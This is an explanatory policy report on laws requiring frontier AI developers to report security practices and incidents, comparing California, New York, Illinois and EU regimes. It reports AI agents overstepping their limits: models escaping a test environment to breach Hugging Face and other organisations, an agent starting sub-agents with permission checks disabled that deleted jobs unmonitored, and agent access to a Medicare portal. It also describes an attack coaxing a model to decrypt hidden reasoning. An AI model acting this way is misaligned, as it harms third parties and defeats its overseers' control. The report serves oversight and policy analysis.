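# Mandatory Security Reporting by AI Developers: Laws, Metrics and Lessons from Other Sectors

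## What security reporting is and why AI developers are asked for it

In security reporting, a company tells outsiders, usually a regulator and sometimes the public, how it protects its systems and what has gone wrong with them. The law already requires this of banks, power companies, hospitals and defence contractors. More recently, lawmakers have begun to place similar duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law sets its own definition of these developers, usually based on computing power and revenue.

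Reporting duties are based on the assumption that a company will run its security better if it has to describe it to others, or at least that others will notice when its security is poor. How likely this is depends on what the company holds, what it has to disclose, and what others can do with that information.

### What a frontier developer has to protect

The first thing to protect is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of a system exfiltration. A thief gets a product that was very expensive to train, without the filters that the developer places around it, and is then in the same position as someone who downloads public weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes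 Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that a model's safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once its weights are public.

Training methods are also worth stealing, and they take up far less space, since a good idea can fit in a chat message. Outsiders can even extract some of what a developer knows by using its models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* describes a campaign to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI dates the campaign from July 2026 and partly attributes it to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI says the operators did not break any encryption or enter any database. In one technique, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. A reporting rule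 limited to unauthorised access to stored data would probably not cover this.

Developers also have to protect credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to everything else. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a company's models. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. These details come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of a long document that Anthropic had published the day before. Anthropic reported that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that the contractors did not access model weights or customer data.

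Developers also have to guard the computing clusters (banks of chips) on which they train and run models, and the AI agents working on those clusters. Agents are models that carry out tasks with their own tools and permissions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its most capable models extensively for its own research and engineering, and that its Claude models write a "large majority" of its product code. An agent with that much access can do damage without any intruder. The same blog describes an Anthropic employee giving an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

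### What a company can be made to report

A practice report regularly describes the security measures a company has in place, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report follows a particular event, so a rule that requires incident reports needs a reporting threshold and a reporting clock. The threshold is the test an event must meet before the company has to report it. The clock is how long the company has to report and when that period starts.

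Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed practice reports that any frontier developer publishes voluntarily, or at least the most discussed. They come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. It also covers incidents, including the April key theft. But readers of a periodic report don't learn about an incident until the next edition comes out. An incident report due within days or hours would reach people who still had time to act.

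Either sort of report can be public or confidential, and many are partly both. The August edition lists ten controls on model weights, including a rule that two people must approve access and limits on how fast data can leave the network, which slow theft because weights are very large files. Six of the ten controls have caveats, which Anthropic redacted. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic also did not identify the six controls. There is a decent reason for this secrecy, since a precise list of weak points would help attackers, but it also leaves public readers unable to tell a strong control from a nominal one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own rulebook for these documents, has sections on redaction and external review, but the company can change those rules.

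A duty to report on security is different from a duty to meet a security standard, though people often confuse the two. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats them separately. Security requirements establish how a company must protect its systems, while reporting, like audits and inspections, is a way to find out whether it does. Enforcement is a further step. For example, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its current protections do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers armed with chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. This candid answer would fully comply with a duty only to report, but it would amount to admitting a violation if a standard required defence against states.

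California's SB 53 falls somewhere between the two. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the law's requirement that large frontier developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer must therefore follow its framework, but it largely chooses which commitments to include.

### A breach of a developer and a breach by a model

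A breach of a developer occurs when someone gains unauthorised access to its systems, data or model weights, as in the April key theft. A breach by a model occurs when a developer's AI system gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems.

The best-known AI cases of 2026 belong to the second group. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) covered the two July disclosures that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's had broken into three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given them access to the internet.

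Some events are hard to classify. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach private code at OpenAI. This looks like a breach of one developer, OpenAI, carried out with a rival's model. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) adds that the researchers did it as part of security testing. If OpenAI had agreed to the test in advance, the access might not count as unauthorised.

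The distinction matters because rules in other sectors were written for the first kind of event. The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, in nuclear power, electricity, health care, payment cards and elsewhere, exist to safeguard sensitive data or physical assets. When an intruder enters a hospital's network, the hospital is the victim, holds most of the evidence and must file the report. When a model breaches another organisation's systems, the victim may know only that somebody attacked it, while the developer or its testing contractor holds the transcripts that would explain the attack. The developer's own network may be intact, so a reporting threshold based on break-ins to the company's systems would not be met.

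Without a reporting rule, outsiders have to ask developers for information. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered about its three incidents. The office asked what period, models and types of evaluation were covered by the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, and whether the company could now affirm that there were only three incidents. It also pressed Anthropic on disclosure to governments and affected parties. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic has since promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria, which it will set itself, for what it reports and when.

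### The case for compulsion

The first argument is that outsiders cannot see how secure a developer is. Customers can judge a model's answers by using it, but they cannot tell how many employees could copy its weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed safety and security practices among the subjects on which information is scarce.

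Without official security reports, the public may have to rely on leaks. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* repeated this but noted that Reuters could not verify it. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* simply put both companies below level 3. The public therefore has two versions of a leaked rating on a matter that both companies treat as serious.

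The second argument is that a developer bears only part of the loss from a theft, so it may spend less on security than society would want. Suppose that a security measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of losing the weights by one percentage point. If the theft would cost the developer $2 billion in business, the measure saves it $20 million on average, which is too little to justify the expense. If the same theft would cost other people another $8 billion, through harms such as cyberattacks run on the stolen model, the measure is worth $100 million in total. In general, a developer buys protection when Δp × L(own) exceeds the cost, where Δp is the fall in the probability of theft and L(own) is the developer's loss. Society would want it bought whenever Δp × (L(own) + L(others)) exceeds the cost, where L(others) is the loss to everyone else.

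These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of L(others). Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has little precedent to show how a private company's security lapse could do great harm to society. Opinion inside the industry has shifted, though. In mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that by December 2026 Anthropic saw protecting the strongest models as a matter of national security and said it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state threats.

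Competition widens the gap. Stronger protection requires isolating computers from outside networks, tightly controlling suppliers and giving fewer staff access, which slows research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in the Financial Times story that this slowdown has a real economic cost, as World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* relayed. A developer falls behind if it bears that cost and its rivals don't. Mitch and colleagues conclude that developers may have a reason to hold back on security if they believe their peers are doing so.

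Reporting addresses the first of these arguments directly but the second and third only indirectly, because a report does not itself make the developer pay for other people's losses. Someone has to read the report and make weak security expensive for the developer.

### The case against

Developers have strong reasons to protect their model weights and training methods, because their business depends on them and losing them would give rivals the results of years of work. The largest developers also have the money and engineers to protect themselves without government help. Mitch and colleagues present this view fairly, and they also describe the risks of getting intervention wrong: strict requirements could shut out smaller companies and slow American developers while Chinese competitors work under looser rules.

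*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published safety policy as of December 2025, eleven of which commit to measures for securing model weights. OpenAI says it shared its findings on the reasoning-extraction campaign through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and through government channels, so at least some information sharing is voluntary.

This argument is strongest where the developer itself would bear most of the loss. It is much weaker when a model commits the breach, because the damage is to someone else's property from the start. The published policies are also promises, and they are hard to compare. Mitch and colleagues found that developers refer to different security standards and set different thresholds for increasing protection. Eleven companies have committed to securing their model weights, but a reader can't tell from those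 commitments which of them could stop a competent thief.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, and The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

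According to the Times, the executives stayed silent for two reasons. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason applies the reasoning of consumer data protection, which treats the exposure of other people's records as the harm and so gives little weight to the theft of AI designs. The second depended on who the attacker was, which the company judged without asking the agency best placed to check.

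After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* covers an interview in which he said the company had told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied the connection.

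It seems safe to accept that the breach happened, but nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what the hacker read or whether he worked alone. The details come from two people whom the Times did not name. *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024), which carried Reuters copy, and *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) repeat the Times account without independently confirming it. The Times was also suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, which it disclosed to readers. But Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach under his own name before the story ran, and OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in the Times, disputed his claims about the company's work without denying the intrusion.

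Lawmakers and regulators have since introduced some disclosure duties. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that makes listed companies disclose material cyber incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both still preparing to list in early October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules apply to frontier developers whether or not they are listed, and both require reports of certain serious incidents. Whether a stranger reading engineers' messages would qualify depends on how each defines an incident. The duty to publish a framework would not have revealed the episode, because a framework describes what a developer intends to do.

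### From measurement to action

A report can improve security only if several steps all happen. Someone first has to measure security, preferably with a security metric, which is a measure defined so that results can be compared between companies or across years. The company then has to report the result, including the bad parts. Next, someone has to check the report, as an outside assessor does in an independent audit. Self-attestation, in which a company signs its own statement that it meets a requirement, skips this step. The report then has to reach a reader who understands it and is allowed to see the parts that matter, which in Anthropic's case would include the six redacted caveats. Finally, that reader has to act. A regulator might order a repair, a large customer might switch to another company, or the company's own board might approve the $50 million after all.

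## What enacted laws require AI developers to report

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report on security. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied during the incidents of 2026. The EU's AI Act covers the makers of general-purpose AI models, which handle many different tasks. Their duties began in August 2025, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, could engage with them only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

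The state laws share much of their wording. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated an amendment that became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A comparison of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with *California SB 53* (2025), from the public AI legislation archive AGORA, shows that long stretches match word for word. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same text and adds a yearly outside audit. The differences among the three are often only a few words long, but some of them matter a good deal.

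### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the laws' civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

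New York's law covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but no security information.

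In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. A mid-sized developer could therefore easily have to report to the EU but not to California.

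### What a developer has to write about its security

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics. The one devoted to security is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also cover how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The list does not include training methods, credentials or computing clusters, though a developer may choose to cover them.

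The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. It does not have to cover the security of the model's weights.

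Every three months, a large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by specifying it in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

The legislators seem to have wanted more uniform reporting than they required. SB 53's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's findings use almost the same phrase. But the operative clauses only require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Suppose one company writes that two people must approve every copy of its weights and that 40 employees can request one, while another writes that it follows industry-leading access controls. Both have probably complied. The laws don't require developers to report how many people can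 copy the weights, how long they take to detect an intruder, or any other value that a reader could compare across companies.

The penalties may even push developers towards the vaguer answer. All three state laws allow fines for a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer promises to require two approvals for copying model weights, it breaks its framework the first time an engineer copies them with one. A breach is much harder to prove when the promise is for "industry-leading" controls. New York's law partly counters this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, though how much detail is enough will depend on the regulator. The California and Illinois laws have no such wording.

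Two other provisions could make reports easier to compare. Illinois requires the risk summaries that accompany new models to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to collect but doesn't prevent them from being vague. New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements by rule, including information about what happened after an incident, and could use that power to ask for numbers. Proposals such as the federal FRONTIER Act also respond to the lack of numerical reporting requirements.

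The EU goes into more detail, mostly through its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare. Article 55 of the Act requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each signatory defines a security goal that names the attackers it means to keep out, then describes the measures intended to meet that goal. An appendix sets common objectives, such as controlling copies of unreleased weights and guarding against insiders, but a signatory can use other measures that achieve the same ends. Signatories send the resulting documents to the AI Office.

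This gives the AI Office a common checklist, which the American regulators lack, but not a common scale for comparing signatories' security. Two signatories can name the same kind of attacker and mean quite different levels of skill, and the Code does not require them to report a test result that would show which is better protected.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

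So these states require developers to report weight theft, the focus of much of the debate on AI security, only once it has led to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights in January and used them in a June attack that shut down a hospital and injured patients, the developer would have no duty to report until June. If the service used the weights quietly for research, the developer might never have to report the theft.

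There is arguably one exception. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident in which a model does certain things. These include evading its developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Property includes intangible property, so if a model copied its own weights outside the company and the loss exceeded $1 billion, a lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable even if no one was hurt. A fall in the company's share value would not count, since each statute excludes loss of equity. The argument also would not cover an ordinary theft by people, because the model would not have done anything.

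SB 53's section on whistleblowers contains a second, wider definition, under which weight theft also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. It does not add to what the company must report, so it does not close the gap. Illinois uses the narrow definition for both reporting and whistleblower protection.

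Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to document "serious incidents" and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's general definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives signatories a separate deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has been injured. It expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, even by the model itself.

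The two breaches of developers described earlier show how the American and European definitions differ. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI involved no weights and no injury, so it would not have been reportable under the state laws. It would probably have fallen outside the Code as well, because the Code's deadlines depend on whether a model was involved. The April 2026 key theft let outsiders use Anthropic's models, which is not the same as accessing their weights, so the state definitions would not cover it. However, a European regulator could reasonably call it a serious cybersecurity breach.

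### Clocks, recipients and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls considerably shorter.

The states also differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which can be well before it is sure. New York's deadline runs from that point "or" from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a company has a reasonable belief on Monday and formally determines on Friday that an incident occurred, the statute does not make clear which day counts. In all three states, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent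 risk of death or serious injury.

The EU Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

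The required contents of a report differ almost as much as the deadlines. California's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer could fill in the form without naming the organisation its model had attacked. The Code requires a signatory to describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and later the root cause.

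The table compares the regimes. For the EU, it combines the binding Act with the Code, which binds only its signatories.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
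| What they must say about security | How they approach securing unreleased weights | In detail, how they handle securing unreleased weights | How they approach securing unreleased weights | Act: adequate protection of model and infrastructure. Code: a security goal and the measures that meet it |
| Incidents that count | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | Same | Same | Serious incidents; the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft |
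| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
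| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, because the higher of the two limits applies, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. California could fine the same company at most $1 million for a violation, which is 0.005% of its revenue. The same fine would be 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. California's fine alone would be unlikely to make a large developer disclose something it badly wanted to hide from the state, though a lawsuit by the Attorney General would also be public and embarrassing.

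Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public will see annual summaries without company names, starting with California's in 2027.

A developer may eventually be able to satisfy several of these laws with one filing. The state regulators can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires any substitute to include independent audits, and New York requires a copy of each report sent to federal authorities.

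### Two incidents under the four laws

The breach of Hugging Face shows how the reporting deadlines work. OpenAI's models attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed the attack to its models on 20 July. It disclosed this publicly the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

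The breach probably was not a critical safety incident under the law in California, the only state with one in force. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and there is no sign of a death or injury. The models' conduct did fit the definition of catastrophic risk, because they escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But Hugging Face contained the attack, so it is implausible that the damage reached the law's threshold of a billion dollars.

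The remaining clause applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, which is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion for evaluations would not obviously apply. It is less clear that getting past a control amounts to deceiving the company that set it. The developer makes the initial decision about whether to report, and its lawyers could defend either choice.

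If the clause did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force, would have given it until 23 July. If the AI Act applied, the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI told the Commission before announcing the incident publicly on 21 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said at a briefing on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed Brussels of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". An earlier Euractiv story described OpenAI's notice as made under the AI Act.

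OpenAI did well on timing once it knew, but none of the deadlines would have counted the week between the end of the attack and the attribution. Because the deadlines run from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one that spots its own agents at once. The "reasonable belief" test reduces this problem a little. If OpenAI had held enough evidence on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 20 July, the day of the attribution. Proving what a company could reasonably have believed on a given day would require its internal logs.

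Hugging Face could also have filed a report itself, because SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. However, the state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A victim who cannot identify the model would also struggle to explain why the event qualifies.

Reporting took much longer in the other case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI agent incidents, lists access to a Medicare portal in Australia among the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The access occurred on 18 June 2026 and was reported to the government on 10 September, 84 days later. If OpenAI had known about it that day, California's deadline would have been 3 July, the Code's 23 June, and the hypothetical ones in New York and Illinois 21 June.

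But no reporting deadline starts to run until discovery, so 84 days alone does not establish lateness. Counting back from 10 September, as the last column does, is more useful.

| Law | Would the Hugging Face breach count? | Deadline counted from 20 July | Earliest discovery of the Medicare access that would make 10 September on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only under the deception clause, which is arguable | 4 August | 26 August |
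| New York RAISE Act (hypothetical) | Same | 23 July | 7 September |
| Illinois SB 315 (hypothetical) | Same | 23 July | 7 September |
| EU Code | Probably, if the AI Act applies | 25 July | 5 September |

These dates matter only if the Medicare access was reportable. Reading or exposing other people's data is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, however many people are affected. Without an injury or vast damage, a reporting duty would again depend on deception. Under the Code, access to a government health portal could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, but the connection to the EU is weak. A report to Australian authorities would not satisfy any of the four laws, because each specifies who must receive reports.

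The three intrusions Anthropic disclosed on 30 July raise the same problem of definition. As with OpenAI, the Commission heard about them first, but its legal right to do so is disputed.

### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the breach "likely falls outside the AI Act's reporting regime" for this reason. Bot Mutiny summarises a Euronews article in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took the same view. He said that the Act's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

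The Commission reads the law differently. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

That comparison is a reason to regulate escapes, but it doesn't show that this law does. The exemption depends on whether a developer has placed a model on the market, and an escape doesn't obviously count as that, even if it causes damage. Article 2(8) does exclude testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data. Nobody at OpenAI intended to test its agents on Hugging Face.

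A narrower argument seems stronger. *After an AI Broke Into Hugging Face*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already a released product in Europe. Its provider therefore already had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. On this view, the exemption for models that have not reached the market does not apply to it. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, so OpenAI could still argue that the other model was at fault, or that the version tested differed from the one on sale. But that dispute would be about the facts of one incident, and the Commission could ask questions without relying on its broader theory.

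If Küsters and Scannell are right, the AI Act's reporting duty won't cover breaches by unreleased models until a court or legislator changes it. This matters beyond the present case because a frontier developer's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released yet, and a model's breaches are most likely to be unexpected while it is still in testing. The American laws don't have this gap. They define a frontier model by its training rather than its release, and their incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

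### The EU's first information requests

Developers choose what to include in an incident report, but Article 91 lets the Commission ask them its own questions. The Commission first used this power in August 2026.

Sources disagree about when the requests went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while an article on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a reporter on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Mätzler was also well placed to know when the letters arrived, since his firm represents AI providers in dealings with the EU. The mistake may come from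 a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quoted a few days later.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies but asked only some of them about security, and that smaller number is unpublished. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and went to those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. She said the security questions went only to some developers of "the most advanced" models. Mätzler's account fits with this, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) could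 give the impression that every company had to explain its security, because it cites a Commission spokesman for a total of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and for a list of subjects that included both safety and training.

According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions are more specific than those in the American statutes, but developers can still answer them with a description.

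The Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen said at the time that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The Commission was certainly in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Euronews reported in October that both had received requests about the summer's incidents, after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. These were probably the same requests Virkkunen described in August, since she again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use as the subjects, although a later letter is possible.

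The legal force of these letters is also a little uncertain. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies must answer, but one that ignored the first letter would get a second before it risked a fine. The Mondaq article doesn't mention a second letter and warns of fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for ignoring a request. It adds that an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answer can also bring a fine.

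By early December, no company's reply had become public and the Commission had not announced a finding against anyone. A request is only a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

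These steps let the Commission learn about security without relying on a developer's own account, which it may need to do. According to Euronews, the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, told Virkkunen in early October that inadequate security practices at the leading developers raised concerns that many incidents were going unreported.

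## Proposals for standard security reports from AI developers

In August 2026 the European Commission sent AI developers a set of security questions it had written. The US Commerce Department had proposed the same method two years earlier. Most proposals since the US one let each developer describe its security in its own words, though some add a government test or an outside assessor who can judge whether the security is good enough.

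### The Commerce Department's quarterly survey

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers. It would have applied to any US company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. The rule would have required these companies to notify the bureau of their activities each quarter, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days and any follow-up questions within seven days.

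The questions would cover the company's training plans, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They would also cover who owned and held the model weights and what physical and cyber measures protected them, as well as the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The bureau could also ask about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security.

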